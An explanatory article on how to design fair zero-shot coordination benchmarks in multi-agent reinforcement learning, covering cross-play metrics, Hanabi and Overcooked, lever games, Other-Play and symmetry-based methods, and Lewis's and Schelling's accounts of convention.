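# How to design a fair test of coordination with unseen partners: zero-shot coordination benchmarks

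## What does a zero-shot coordination benchmark measure?

Zero-shot coordination (ZSC) is an agent's ability to cooperate well with a partner it has never trained with, without practice rounds or prior agreement on how to play the particular game. The term comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. A ZSC benchmark consists of a task, a set of test partners, and a rule for scoring the results.

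Coordinating with an unseen partner is hard because good teams rely on conventions. A convention is a way of acting or signalling that works because both partners follow it, though another would have worked about as well. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that meet head-on and can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. Robots that learn together settle on one side at random and stop colliding, but robots from separate training runs crash half the time because they may have learned different sides.

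### Cooperative games and policies

In a fully cooperative game all agents receive the same reward, so nobody gains by misleading a partner, but a stranger can still be at least as hard to deal with as an opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, an opponent's blunder cannot hurt an agent that has planned for the opponent's best play, whereas in a cooperative game a partner's blunder lowers the reward for both players, most of all when the agent's plan relied on a competent partner. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small decision trees. When the human errs, an agent that expected 3 points gets 7 in the competitive tree, while an agent that expected 8 gets 1 in the cooperative tree.

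The standard model of such games is the Dec-POMDP, short for decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. At each time step, each agent receives its own observation of the game's state, which may be only partly visible, and chooses an action. The combined actions determine the next state and a single reward that all agents share, possibly with some randomness. Either the game ends after a set number of steps, or a discount factor makes later rewards count for less.

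A policy is an agent's complete rule of behaviour, which assigns a probability to each available action given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Even if this rule is fixed during the test, the agent can still respond to what its partner did three moves ago, because the rule takes the whole history as input. For a two-player game, J(π₁, π₂) is the expected total reward when the first player follows policy π₁ and the second follows π₂. Ordinary cooperative training aims to find a pair with the highest J, and complex games often have many such pairs.

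### Self-play, cross-play and the gap between them

Self-play (SP) means training or testing an agent with its own training partner, often a copy of itself. Cross-play (XP) means testing agents from separate training runs with each other. Suppose a researcher runs the same code S times and changes only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events of training. Each run yields one policy for each seat. Let J(i, j) be the average score when the first seat holds the policy from run i and the second seat the policy from run j. These scores fill a square table, the cross-play matrix, and Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the averages from it as follows:

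SP = (1 / S) × the sum of J(i, i) over all runs i

XP = (1 / (S(S − 1))) × the sum of J(i, j) over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j

SP-XP gap = SP − XP

SP is the mean of the diagonal entries, and XP is the mean of the off-diagonal entries. The matrix below uses invented numbers for three runs of a game with a maximum of 25 points.

| First seat ↓ / second seat → | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
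| Run A | 24 | 4 | 20 |
| Run B | 2 | 23 | 3 |
| Run C | 18 | 7 | 22 |

The self-play average is (24 + 23 + 22) / 3 = 23. The six other cells sum to 54, which gives a cross-play average of 9 and a gap of 14. But a gap of 14 isn't typical of any pairing. A and C score almost as well with each other as they do in self-play, while B scores poorly with both. Without run B, the cross-play average would be 19 and the gap 4. A reader who sees only the average can tell that something went wrong, but not that two of the three runs found compatible conventions.

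Real cross-play matrices are uneven in the same way. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve agents for the card game Hanabi with a strong self-play method, using four network designs and three seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. With Other-Play, a training method that relabels the game at random for each agent, the cross-play average rose to 15.32, or 18.28 when the researchers left out the worst of the twelve agents. Each agent takes part in a sixth of all pairings, so one unusual run can change the average a lot. Because pairings share agents, the cells are also not independent measurements. Wolski and colleagues therefore estimate their error margins from pairings in which each seed appears only once.

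A benchmark should report the self-play and cross-play scores along with the gap between them, because a small gap can also mean that the agents play badly. Hu and colleagues tried and abandoned a family of approaches based on levels of human strategic reasoning. At the lowest level, the agents scored 1.04 in self-play and 1.06 in cross-play, with almost no gap because they could hardly play. A method can also give up some self-play score for a much higher cross-play score, which is worthwhile for ZSC.

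Hu and colleagues present cross-play as an easy-to-measure proxy for play with people. If agents trained with the same method score poorly with each other, they are unlikely to succeed with agents from another method, let alone with humans. A high cross-play score, however, shows only that agents trained with the same method are compatible with each other. Whether that is enough depends on what the benchmark is for.

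### Two aims under one name

Researchers use "zero-shot coordination" for two different problems. Hu and colleagues posed the first, in which several designers build agents that will have to interact in situations nobody can specify yet. The designers cannot coordinate on the strategies their agents end up with, but they can agree on a learning rule, and the problem is which one to choose. The example is self-driving cars from different firms, which meet in novel traffic every day. A benchmark for this problem tests a learning algorithm, on the assumption that the partner's designer has adopted the same algorithm for the same purpose.

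Treutlein and colleagues turned this into a formal game. Each designer receives the same problem with its states, actions and observations relabelled at random, and trains a whole team on it with the agreed algorithm. One agent from each team then plays with the other designers' agents. The game has a loophole, because it is optimal for all the designers to rank the candidate policies with the same arbitrary function and take the top one. In the experiments, this function was a neural network with random weights generated from a shared seed. The designers end up with the same convention, but only because they hold the same code, which amounts to a prior agreement. Treutlein and colleagues propose a revised definition that lets designers share high-level ideas for an algorithm but not seeds, parameters or code. They concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

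The second problem is older. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged the field to build an agent that can join previously unknown teammates, as a footballer joins a pick-up game abroad. Their test starts with a pool of teammates, each of which can reach some minimum score as part of at least one team from the pool. The evaluator draws a competent team at random and replaces one randomly chosen member with the candidate agent. The evaluator does the same with a rival candidate, repeats the process over many teams and tasks, and compares the total scores. The test evaluates only the candidate agent and takes the teammates as given, whether they are old software, robots from another laboratory, or programs not built to recognise that they are in a team.

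This second problem is called ad hoc teamwork. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, characterise it by three assumptions: no prior coordination, no control over the teammates, and a common objective. They class ZSC as the special case in which all agents receive identical rewards. Hu and colleagues instead contrast an ad hoc agent, which typically learns about its teammates during the interaction, with a ZSC agent, which has no time to update its policy and needs to fit only with partners also built for the zero-shot setting. Later usage has blurred the distinction further. *CooT* (2025), which introduces a method for adapting to partners from a few games, treats ZSC as the strand of ad hoc teamwork in which agents do not adapt at test time, and does not require the partner to share an algorithm.

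For a benchmark designer the choice of partner matters more than the label, and a game with ten levers shows why. Two players each pull one lever without communicating. If they choose the same lever they are paid, otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1.0 and the tenth pays 0.9. Nothing distinguishes the nine from one another. A self-play pair settles on one of the nine, and separate runs settle on different ones. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best ad hoc agent for a population of such partners picks at random among the nine, while the best ZSC policy always pulls the 0.9 lever, the only one that strangers can single out. Working out the average payoffs gives this table:

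| Agent under test | With self-play partners | With partners that always pull the 0.9 lever |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random among the nine | 0.11 | 0 |
| Always pulls the 0.9 lever | 0 | 0.9 |

Each agent is the best possible with one set of partners and worthless with the other. Both columns are valid: the right-hand one measures coordination between agents that share an algorithm, and the left-hand one measures coordination with whoever turns up, if they happen to be self-play agents. A score therefore has no definite meaning without a description of the partners.

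The first aim requires partners that other people have built from the same description of the algorithm. Wolski and colleagues describe the ideal as several independent parties each implementing the algorithm from scratch, but note that this takes too many resources to be practical. Researchers usually substitute inter-seed cross-play, which pairs runs of the same code that differ only in their seed. The second aim requires held-out partners, which the tested agent has not met in training and which come from a different process than its training partners. This is stricter than the original ad hoc test, in which Stone and colleagues allowed the candidate to know the pool in advance, though not which members would appear. Some researchers report both kinds of result. For example, *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) separates intra-algorithm cross-play,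 where the partner comes from the same method with another seed, from inter-algorithm cross-play, where it comes from other methods.

### Hanabi

Most work on the first aim has used Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards in games with two or three players, and four cards in larger games. Players see everyone's cards except their own.

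On each turn a player does one of three things:

- *Hint.* The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in one teammate's hand that matches it. At least one card must match. A hint costs one of the team's information tokens, of which there are eight at the start.
- *Discard.* The player throws away a card, face up, draws a new one and recovers a token. This is possible only when the team has fewer than eight.
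- *Play.* The player puts down a card, with or without knowing what it is. If it is the next card for its colour, it joins the stack, and a completed stack earns back a token. If not, the card is lost and the team loses one of its three lives. Either way the player draws a replacement.

The game ends when the team completes all five stacks or loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and everyone has had one last turn. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores zero. Bard and colleagues follow that rule, but Hu and colleagues let such a team keep its points. Scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, especially for badly matched partners, who often lose all their lives.

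The game deliberately limits hints. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29, too few to identify both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards it needs to play, so players have to infer more from a hint than its literal content. If a teammate points out a single red card, the rules guarantee only that it is red, but the receiver may infer that it is also playable, since there would be little reason to mention it otherwise. The literal content is grounded communication, meaning that the rules guarantee its truth whatever the sender intends. The rest depends on how the sender chooses hints, and separate training runs develop different conventions for this. One agent that Bard and colleagues trained used colour hints to mean that the partner could probably discard its fourth card. Another, trained with the same method, used the different colours to indicate which card to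 play. In two-player games, the ten best of these agents each scored 20 or more when paired with themselves, but some of them scored practically nothing with any of the others.

Bard and colleagues' software tracks past hints for the agents by default, so the standard version does not test memory. Their proposed test with strangers is also not strictly zero-shot, because the agent first sees ten games that its partners, drawn from a held-out pool, have played among themselves.

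### Overcooked

The other common benchmark is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, which Carroll and colleagues built to study cooperation between humans and AI. Two players control cooks in a small grid kitchen. They take onions from a dispenser, put three of them in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the players a shared reward of 20. At every step a player can move in one of four directions, wait, or "interact" with the tile in front, for example to pick up or put down an onion. An episode lasts 400 steps and the score is the total reward, so 200 points means ten soups.

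The five kitchen layouts pose different problems. Cramped Room is a tight shared space where the cooks easily collide. Asymmetric Advantages makes a different part of the job easier for each cook. In Coordination Ring, the cooks have to travel around a loop between opposite corners without blocking each other. Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can complete a soup alone. Counter Circuit rewards the less obvious plan of passing onions across a central counter instead of carrying them around it.

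Both cooks see the whole kitchen. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, note that agents in a fully observable game without private information may not need to communicate. But a player cannot see the partner's plan, such as whether the other cook is about to fetch a dish or another onion.

Carroll and colleagues tested for the second aim. They recorded people playing together, split the recordings into two sets, and trained a model on each set to imitate the players. One model was available for training agents. The other was used only as a test partner, called a human proxy because it stands in for a person. Agents trained through self-play did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with this proxy.

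### Three criteria for a benchmark

Hanabi and Overcooked became standard before anyone had set out in general terms what a ZSC benchmark should contain. A recent attempt comes from Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a review of how multi-agent methods cope with changed conditions. In their scheme a ZSC test holds the task fixed and changes the partner. They give three criteria:

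1. *Several viable conventions.* The task must allow a range of workable ways to coordinate, so that agents cannot succeed by fitting a single dominant solution.
2. *Diverse held-out partners.* The test should use unseen agents that differ in how they learned, in their built-in biases or in the auxiliary rewards that shaped their training.
3. *Implicit interaction.* Agents should see only part of the state and have limited means of communication, so that they must infer a partner's intent from its behaviour.

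The first and third criteria concern the task, and the second concerns the partners. None of them covers the scoring rule, even though an average can hide a lot, as the invented matrix above shows. The second criterion is also closer to the ad hoc reading of ZSC. An agent that must cope with anyone needs to face partners with different biases and training rewards, but Hu, Lerer and colleagues only asked for coordination between parties who have agreed on an algorithm.

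Hu, Hady and colleagues name Hanabi and Overcooked as prominent examples of suitable benchmarks, Hanabi for its strict limits on communication and Overcooked for its multiple emergent conventions. However, their comparison of environments lists Hanabi as partially observable and Overcooked as fully observable, which seems to conflict with the third criterion. Gessler and colleagues reject the original Overcooked as a zero-shot coordination benchmark.

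## Why must a task allow several incompatible conventions?

If a task has only one good way to cooperate, any two competent agents will cooperate well because each has found the same solution. A high cross-play score then shows only that the agents can play, which their self-play score had already shown. The philosopher David Lewis excluded such cases from his definition of a coordination problem in *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view in philosophy, and Lewis's terms apply to cooperative games almost unchanged.

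In a game with a shared reward, a combination of actions is a proper equilibrium if any one player would have lowered the reward by acting differently. Lewis requires a coordination problem to have at least two proper equilibria. With a single equilibrium, players can usually reason their way to it. Lewis proves that in a finite two-player game with identical payoffs and one equilibrium, each player can repeatedly rule out actions that are never the best reply to anything the partner might do, until each has only one action left.

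A task with several equilibria doesn't test coordination if players can aim at different ones and still succeed. In one of Lewis's examples, the first player has an action that yields a payoff of 1 whatever the partner does. This gives the game two equilibria, but players don't need to choose the same one. Similarly, a cook in Overcooked might have two routes to the onions, neither of which crosses the partner's path. Two training runs may settle on different routes, but their agents would lose no points when paired.

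Under Lewis's first definition, a convention is a regularity in how a population acts in a recurring coordination problem. Everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. Americans drive on the right by convention, because they would drive on the left if they expected everyone else to.

For a benchmark, the conventions must also be about equally good. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 and nine others give 0.9. This is a coordination problem by Lewis's definition, with ten proper equilibria, but every training run that reaches the highest reward ends at the same lever. Separate runs must be able to settle on different conventions, and some Overcooked kitchens allow little variation.

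### The lever game

The game with nine levers at 1 and one at 0.9 meets this condition. Hu and colleagues start with ten levers, each giving a reward of 1 if both players pull it. Strangers can only pick at random, so they match one time in ten and average 0.1. They then lower one lever's reward to 0.9. Although this slightly reduces the rewards on offer, strangers can now get 0.9 by both pulling that lever.

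In the lever game from "Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination, two players score only if they choose the same lever out of ten. Nine levers are worth 1.0 each and one is worth 0.9. Self-play maximises a team's own score, so it never chooses the 0.9 lever. Each run settles on an arbitrary one of the other nine, and agents from separate runs match only one time in nine. In an experiment with 30 seeds, self-play agents scored 1.0 with their training partners but usually failed with agents from other runs. Agents trained with Other-Play scored 0.9 in both cases.

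The argument does not depend on 0.9 being close to 1. Suppose n levers pay 1 and a single distinct lever pays v. Strangers cannot tell the n levers apart, so a rule that both follow can only set the probability p of pulling the distinct lever, and must spread the remainder evenly. Both pull the distinct lever with probability p², and both pull the same ordinary lever with probability (1 − p)² / n. The expected score is therefore

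E(p) = v p² + (1 − p)² / n

This curve is U-shaped, so the best value of p is either 0, which earns 1/n, or 1, which earns v. Strangers should therefore pull the distinct lever whenever v > 1/n. With nine ordinary levers the threshold is 0.11, so even a distinct lever worth 0.12 is better than a random choice among the others. With two ordinary levers the threshold is 0.5. With only one, strangers can identify both levers and simply choose the better one. In the original game, strangers who each pull the 0.9 lever half the time earn an average of only 0.25, compared with 0.9 if they always pull it.

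A player does not need to be sure that the partner will pull the distinct lever. Lewis measures how hard it is to coordinate on an equilibrium by how confident a player must be in the partner for that equilibrium to be worth choosing. Suppose there are n ordinary levers with a reward of 1 and one distinct lever with a reward of v. Let q be the probability that the partner pulls the distinct lever, and assume that the partner otherwise picks an ordinary lever at random. The distinct lever then has an average reward of qv and each ordinary lever has an average reward of (1 − q) / n, so the distinct lever is better when q > 1 / (nv + 1). With nine ordinary levers and v = 0.9, the distinct lever is better if the partner has more than about an 11% chance of pulling it.

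People seem to reason in a similar way. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked people where on a map they would go to meet a partner they could not contact. Even if houses are the most prominent features, two people who each pick one of three houses at random have only a one-in-three chance of meeting. On maps with many houses and one crossroads, people went to the crossroads. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones. Schelling called the sample unscientific, but the pattern fits the arithmetic of the levers. The unique feature on each map is a *focal point*, an option on which the players' expectations of each other converge. Lewis, who drew on these experiments, adds that a focal point need not be the best option and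 "could be uniquely bad".

### Symmetries and Other-Play

Anyone can spot the odd lever out. In Hanabi, an algorithm needs a definition of which differences between options are mere labels. Hu and colleagues define a symmetry φ as a one-to-one relabelling of a game's states, actions and observations that satisfies three conditions for every state s, joint action a, next state s′ and observation o:

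- P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a), so the game moves between states with the same probabilities.
- R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a), so the rewards stay the same.
- O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a)) = O(o | s, a), so each player observes the same things under new names.

If a robot moves around a square room with a goal in the middle, swapping left and right is a symmetry if the swap applies to both the robot's position and its movements. In the lever game, the nine equal levers can be reordered in 9! = 362,880 ways, each of which is a symmetry that leaves the 0.9 lever in place. Hanabi has 5! = 120 symmetries from reordering its five colours. Its ranks are not interchangeable, because players must build each stack from 1 to 5 and the deck holds more 1s than 5s.

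A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If π hints red in some situation, φ(π) hints the colour that φ puts in red's place, in the correspondingly relabelled situation. The two policies score exactly the same in self-play, so nothing in training favours one over the other, and separate runs may end with either. Other-Play replaces the self-play score with the average score against all these relabelled versions of the partner:

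J_OP(π) = the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ

In practice, training works like this:

1. At the start of each game, the program draws a random symmetry for each agent separately.
2. Each agent sees the game through its own relabelling, and the program translates its actions back.
3. Both agents receive the usual shared reward.
4. An ordinary learning method adjusts the policy to increase that reward.

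A lever policy that always pulls "lever 3" is now paired with a partner whose lever 3 may be any of the nine, so it earns 0.11 on average. The policy that pulls the 0.9 lever still earns 0.9. In Hanabi, if an agent uses red hints to mean "play your first card", its partner now receives them as hints about a random colour, so the code stops working. Hints about rank still reach the partner unchanged.

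Other-Play does not remove every private code. Hu and colleagues found that one of their agents trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This code treats all colours alike, so relabelling the colours does not change it.

Other-Play raised the Hanabi cross-play average to 15.32 in 2020. An extra training task, in which each agent predicted whether its cards were playable, discardable or unknown, helped too. The average was 17.65 with this task alone and 22.07 with both. Network design also mattered. Agents with the simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly under Other-Play, while those with more complex networks differed from one another in more ways.

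Twenty members of a board-game club played one game each with the best Other-Play agent and with a published self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. In 20 comparisons on the same deck, the Other-Play agent did better in 15, tied in two and did worse in three. The sample was small, and the players knew the game but were not experts. Still, the result suggests that avoiding arbitrary colour codes helps with people as well as with other programs.

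### When several Other-Play policies tie

Hu and colleagues also argued that designers who cannot share labels cannot do better than agreeing on Other-Play. Treutlein and colleagues showed that the proof assumes, without stating it, that only one policy maximises the Other-Play score. This assumption can fail in a game they define, in which each designer receives a relabelled copy of the problem. They call the search for the best algorithm in that game the label-free coordination problem.

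Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. A match earns 1 and a miss costs 1, and each player sees the other's first choice before the second round. Strangers can only pick at random in the first round. If they miss, they have nothing to go on and pick at random again. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. Renaming the levers does not affect either policy, since "repeat" is still "repeat" under any names, so Other-Play cannot separate them. The expected total scores are:

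| | Partner repeats after a match | Partner switches after a match |
|---|---|---|
| Agent repeats after a match | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Agent switches after a match | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If half the training runs produce each policy, the average is 0, the same as two players would earn by pulling levers at random in both rounds. In the experiments, Other-Play learned both policies equally often. When each designer trained up to 32 candidates and used the shared ranking function to pick one, cross-play scores came close to the theoretical optimum. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that similar ties, rather than imperfect training, may explain why plain Other-Play scored over eight points lower in cross-play than in self-play in Hanabi.

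A preference for repeating what worked seems less arbitrary than that function, and Lewis explains why people would share it. A precedent makes one equilibrium stand out simply because the players reached it last time. If two friends lost each other yesterday and met at a certain corner, they will try that corner if they lose each other again today.

Precedents can be ambiguous, however. Suppose Ann phoned Ben yesterday, the line went dead and Ann called back. Today Ben phones Ann and the line goes dead again. "Do as before" could mean that Ann calls back, or that the original caller, now Ben, does. Lewis answers that people mostly notice the same analogies and ignore the rest. Programs that learn from scratch lack this shared sense of what is natural unless their designers build it in.

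The telephone case also shows that several conventions can remain possible even when the players differ. Lewis reports that when local calls in Oberlin, Ohio, cut off after three minutes, residents developed the convention that the original caller would ring back. The called party could have done it instead, or the older of the two. Treutlein and colleagues gave the players in a lever game distinct roles by assigning one of them an extra task in a third round. Other-Play then learns that one particular role should switch levers after a miss. Treutlein and colleagues find this choice arbitrary and would prefer both players to pick at random, even though that scores lower in the formal problem. Their objection is debatable, because the roles are as much a part of the game as the 0.9 lever is, and only the choice of which role should switch is arbitrary.

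### Expected return symmetries

Relabelling covers only conventions that are exact copies of each other under new names. Two Hanabi teams may use strategies that differ in more than colours, score equally well and still fail together. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, therefore widen the class. An expected return symmetry is a one-to-one transformation of actions and observations that turns every optimal self-play policy into another optimal self-play policy, whether or not it preserves the rules of the game. (The definition covers only policies that give every action some probability, and more to the better ones, so that a transformation has to work in situations that perfect play would never reach.)

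In a small example, two players can coordinate on action 0 or action 1. The two choices lead to different states and give rewards at different times, so swapping them is not a symmetry of the game. But both give the same total reward, so the swap is an expected return symmetry.

Choosing which class of transformations to use in Other-Play involves a trade-off. If the class contains only the transformation that changes nothing, Other-Play becomes ordinary self-play. If it contains every possible rearrangement, the agent must play with mostly hopeless partners and ends up learning the best response to random play. Designers also may not choose a class to suit one policy in one game, because that would build in a prior agreement.

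Agents can learn these transformations without knowing the game's symmetries in advance. For Hanabi, each of five agents trained several self-play policies, searched for transformations that preserved their scores, kept the best eleven, and used them for Other-Play. The results were:

| Training method | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
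| Other-Play with the 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| Other-Play with 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

The result on OvercookedV2, the partially observable successor to Overcooked, is less impressive. On the one layout that Muglich and colleagues tried, mean cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores shrank from about 156 points to 12, almost entirely because the agents did worse with their own partners. A benchmark that ranked methods only by this gap would treat the result as a large improvement.

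Wider symmetries do not solve the two-lever game either. No renaming of levers turns "repeat" into "switch", so the two policies stay in separate classes and the tie remains. With three levers and two rounds, the tie disappears. If the players match in the first round, they can only coordinate by repeating, because they have no way to choose between the other two levers. If they miss, both can move to the lever neither of them pulled. They match a third of the time in the first round and always in the second, so they average 4/3 points if a match earns 1 and a miss earns 0.

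### A basis for choosing among conventions

Adding a lever thus made the game easier for strangers, and so did spoiling one. The difficulty depends on whether the players have some common basis for choosing. With n identical levers, a single round and names shuffled separately for each player, they have none. Whatever rule each player follows, the lever it pulls is equally likely to be any of the partner's n levers, so the chance of a match is exactly 1/n for every pair of algorithms. Playing more games only estimates 1/n more precisely, and a score reliably above 1/n would mean that the players share labels.

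Schelling would object to the shuffling because he argued that good players should use two details that standard game theory left out: what the options are called and what the players know about each other. Asked to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. Asked where and when to meet a stranger in New York, a majority chose Grand Central Station and nearly everyone chose noon. These people used such details, and Schelling argued that we can learn only from experiments how well people do so.

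The objection is strong if the test partners are people, but when agents are trained from scratch, a shared label is more likely to reflect shared code than shared culture. Two copies of a program that breaks ties by taking the first action on the list will match every time and appear to coordinate well. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) prevents this in its repeated lever game by shuffling the levers separately for each player. The paper also includes a one-shot matrix game with no salient solution, and acknowledges that success there depends on forming the same arbitrary convention, which is the opposite of what zero-shot coordination aims for.

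Once labels are gone, strangers can still use the structure of the game, as with the 0.9 lever, and grounded information. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021) start with a partner that acts at random. Its hints carry no hidden meaning, so an agent trained to play well with it learns to rely on their literal content. The agent at each later level trains with the one from the level before. This process needs no list of symmetries, and because every run starts from the same random player, separate runs should in principle reach the same strategy. Hu and colleagues had failed with this idea in 2020 when they trained one level at a time. Cui and colleagues trained all levels at once and obtained competitive results in Hanabi, including with a bot that imitated human players.

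The same reasoning fails in the lever game. With a partner that pulls one of the ten levers at random, each of the nine levers worth 1 earns 0.1 on average, and the lever worth 0.9 earns 0.09. The first trained agent therefore picks one of the nine better levers, and separate runs pick different ones. Other-Play solves this game but doesn't help when the options stay symmetric. For such cases, *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) adds another kind of grounding, which is that both agents are attending to the same thing. A benchmark whose tasks all offer the same basis for choosing will therefore favour the algorithms that exploit it.

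Repeated rounds provide another basis for coordination, since they let players create their own precedent. Suppose that ten identical levers stay in play for 100 rounds and each player sees what the other pulled. Agents that always pull the lever they learned in self-play match in every round or in none, and average 10 points. If both instead pick at random until they match and then keep pulling that lever, they miss about nine rounds and score 91. They do better still if, after a first miss, both choose only between the two levers they have just pulled. They then miss 1.8 rounds on average and score 98.2. Repetition therefore lets the task separate three levels of skill, whereas a single round would measure only luck.

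The table sets out these cases, with no penalty for a miss and the levers' names shuffled for each player:

| Levers and rounds | Trained partners | Best average for strangers | What strangers can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pays 1, nine pay 0.9; one round | 1 | 1 | The highest payoff |
| Nine pay 1, one pays 0.9; one round | 1 | 0.9 | The only lever of its kind |
| Ten pay 1; one round | 1 | 0.1 | Nothing |
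| Two pay 1; two rounds | 2 | 1.25 if all prefer to repeat, 1 if half switch | A precedent, if they read it alike |
| Three pay 1; two rounds | 2 | 1.33 | The levers pulled in round one |
| Ten pay 1; 100 rounds | 100 | At least 98.2 | The levers pulled so far |

A ZSC score should be judged against the third column. An agent that averages 1.33 in the three-lever game has done as well as any agent can with a stranger, although partners trained together score 2. The first game is useless as a test because ordinary self-play already reaches the maximum, and the third game is useless because no algorithm can affect the result.

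Hanabi is far too large for this kind of calculation, but cross-play results give a lower bound. Hu and colleagues' separately trained agents averaged 22.07 out of 25 when paired with each other, and Muglich and colleagues' averaged 21.64, so such agents can find enough in the game to coordinate on. In both cases the agents came from the same research code. Wolski and colleagues tested whether that matters for Other-Play in Yokai, another cooperative card game, by varying details of the program. Agents from eleven versions averaged 4.85 with agents from other versions and 4.89 with agents from their own.

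## When is a low score with strangers not a coordination failure?

Agents can fail with strangers even in a game where they have nothing to agree on. Gessler and colleagues give three possible causes of an SP-XP gap:

- *Weak policies.* A training run is unstable or gets stuck at a mediocre strategy.
- *Brittle policies.* An agent plays well in the situations it met in training but not in others. A stranger who takes a slightly different route, or arrives a moment later, can be enough to put it in an unfamiliar one.
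- *Conflicting conventions.* Both agents are competent and robust, but they follow incompatible conventions.

A low score with strangers is a coordination failure only when the partners follow conflicting conventions. If a benchmark's low scores come from weak or brittle policies, researchers can raise them with steadier training or more varied practice and learn little about coordination.

### Weak policies

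A weak agent creates a gap between self-play and cross-play scores even when the partners are compatible. Suppose one agent scores 24 with a copy of itself, another scores 10 with a copy of itself, and the two score 10 together. Their self-play average is 17, so the gap is 7, even though the pair did as well as the weaker agent does with its own copy.

*ConventionPlay* (2026), a paper on ad hoc collaboration, avoids this problem by comparing each pair with the lower of the two self-play scores. Policies π and π′ can belong to the same convention only if

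J(π, π′) ≥ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − ε

where ε is a small tolerance. They can belong to different conventions only if J(π, π′) falls short of the same minimum by at least a larger margin, δ. The pair in the example has no shortfall, so it counts as compatible.

Wolski and colleagues trained 176 Yokai agents with 22 versions of their program. To remove weak policies, they dropped the eleven versions that averaged less than 5 in self-play before comparing cross-play scores. In one of the remaining versions, three of the eight seeds were still noticeably weaker. Those three make up 38% of the self-play results, but if every seed plays every other, they take part in 18 of the 28 pairings, or 64%. The weak seeds therefore lower the cross-play average more than the self-play average, which makes the method's agents look less compatible than they are.

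### Brittle policies and the Button Game

Gessler and colleagues built a small game to isolate brittleness. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons. The other player, Bob, sees which of 2N light bulbs comes on and guesses the animal. A correct guess earns both players 10 points and a wrong one costs them 10. If Alice presses button *a*, bulb 2*a* lights up for a cat and bulb 2*a* + 1 for a dog. With three buttons, the bulbs are:

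| Alice's button | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bulb 0 | Bulb 1 |
| 1 | Bulb 2 | Bulb 3 |
| 2 | Bulb 4 | Bulb 5 |

An even number always means a cat and an odd number a dog. Bob can guess correctly whatever Alice presses, so the players need no convention. (The game adapts an earlier cat-dog puzzle in which the players do have to choose how to communicate.)

Ten pairs trained in self-play still failed when their agents swapped partners. Each pair had settled on particular buttons, so each Bob had learned the meaning of only a few bulbs. If a Bob that practised with an Alice that always presses button 0 meets one that presses button 2, it sees bulbs 4 and 5 for the first time and responds to them arbitrarily. If each response has an even chance of being right, Bob averages 0 points instead of 10. Gessler and colleagues also trained a Bob as a best response to an Alice that pressed buttons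 at random. This Bob had practised with every bulb, and it scored perfectly in every pairing.

The self-play pairs would seem to follow different conventions under the definition in *ConventionPlay*, because their agents score far lower with partners from other pairs than with their own. But a definition based only on the scores of existing pairs can't distinguish brittle policies from conflicting conventions. It also matters whether some other policy could have done well with all the partners.

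One way to measure this is to suppose that an agent will meet partner A or partner B with equal probability. Let V(A) and V(B) be the best possible scores with each, and let V(A or B) be the best average that a single policy can reach without knowing in advance which partner it has. Then

cost of not knowing the partner = (V(A) + V(B)) / 2 − V(A or B)

In a single round of the lever game, if partner A always pulls one lever worth 1 and partner B always pulls another, the best response to each earns 1. A single policy can match only one of them, so it averages 0.5, which is 0.5 less than the best responses earn. In the Button Game, the same Bob earns 10 with every Alice, so a single policy loses nothing.

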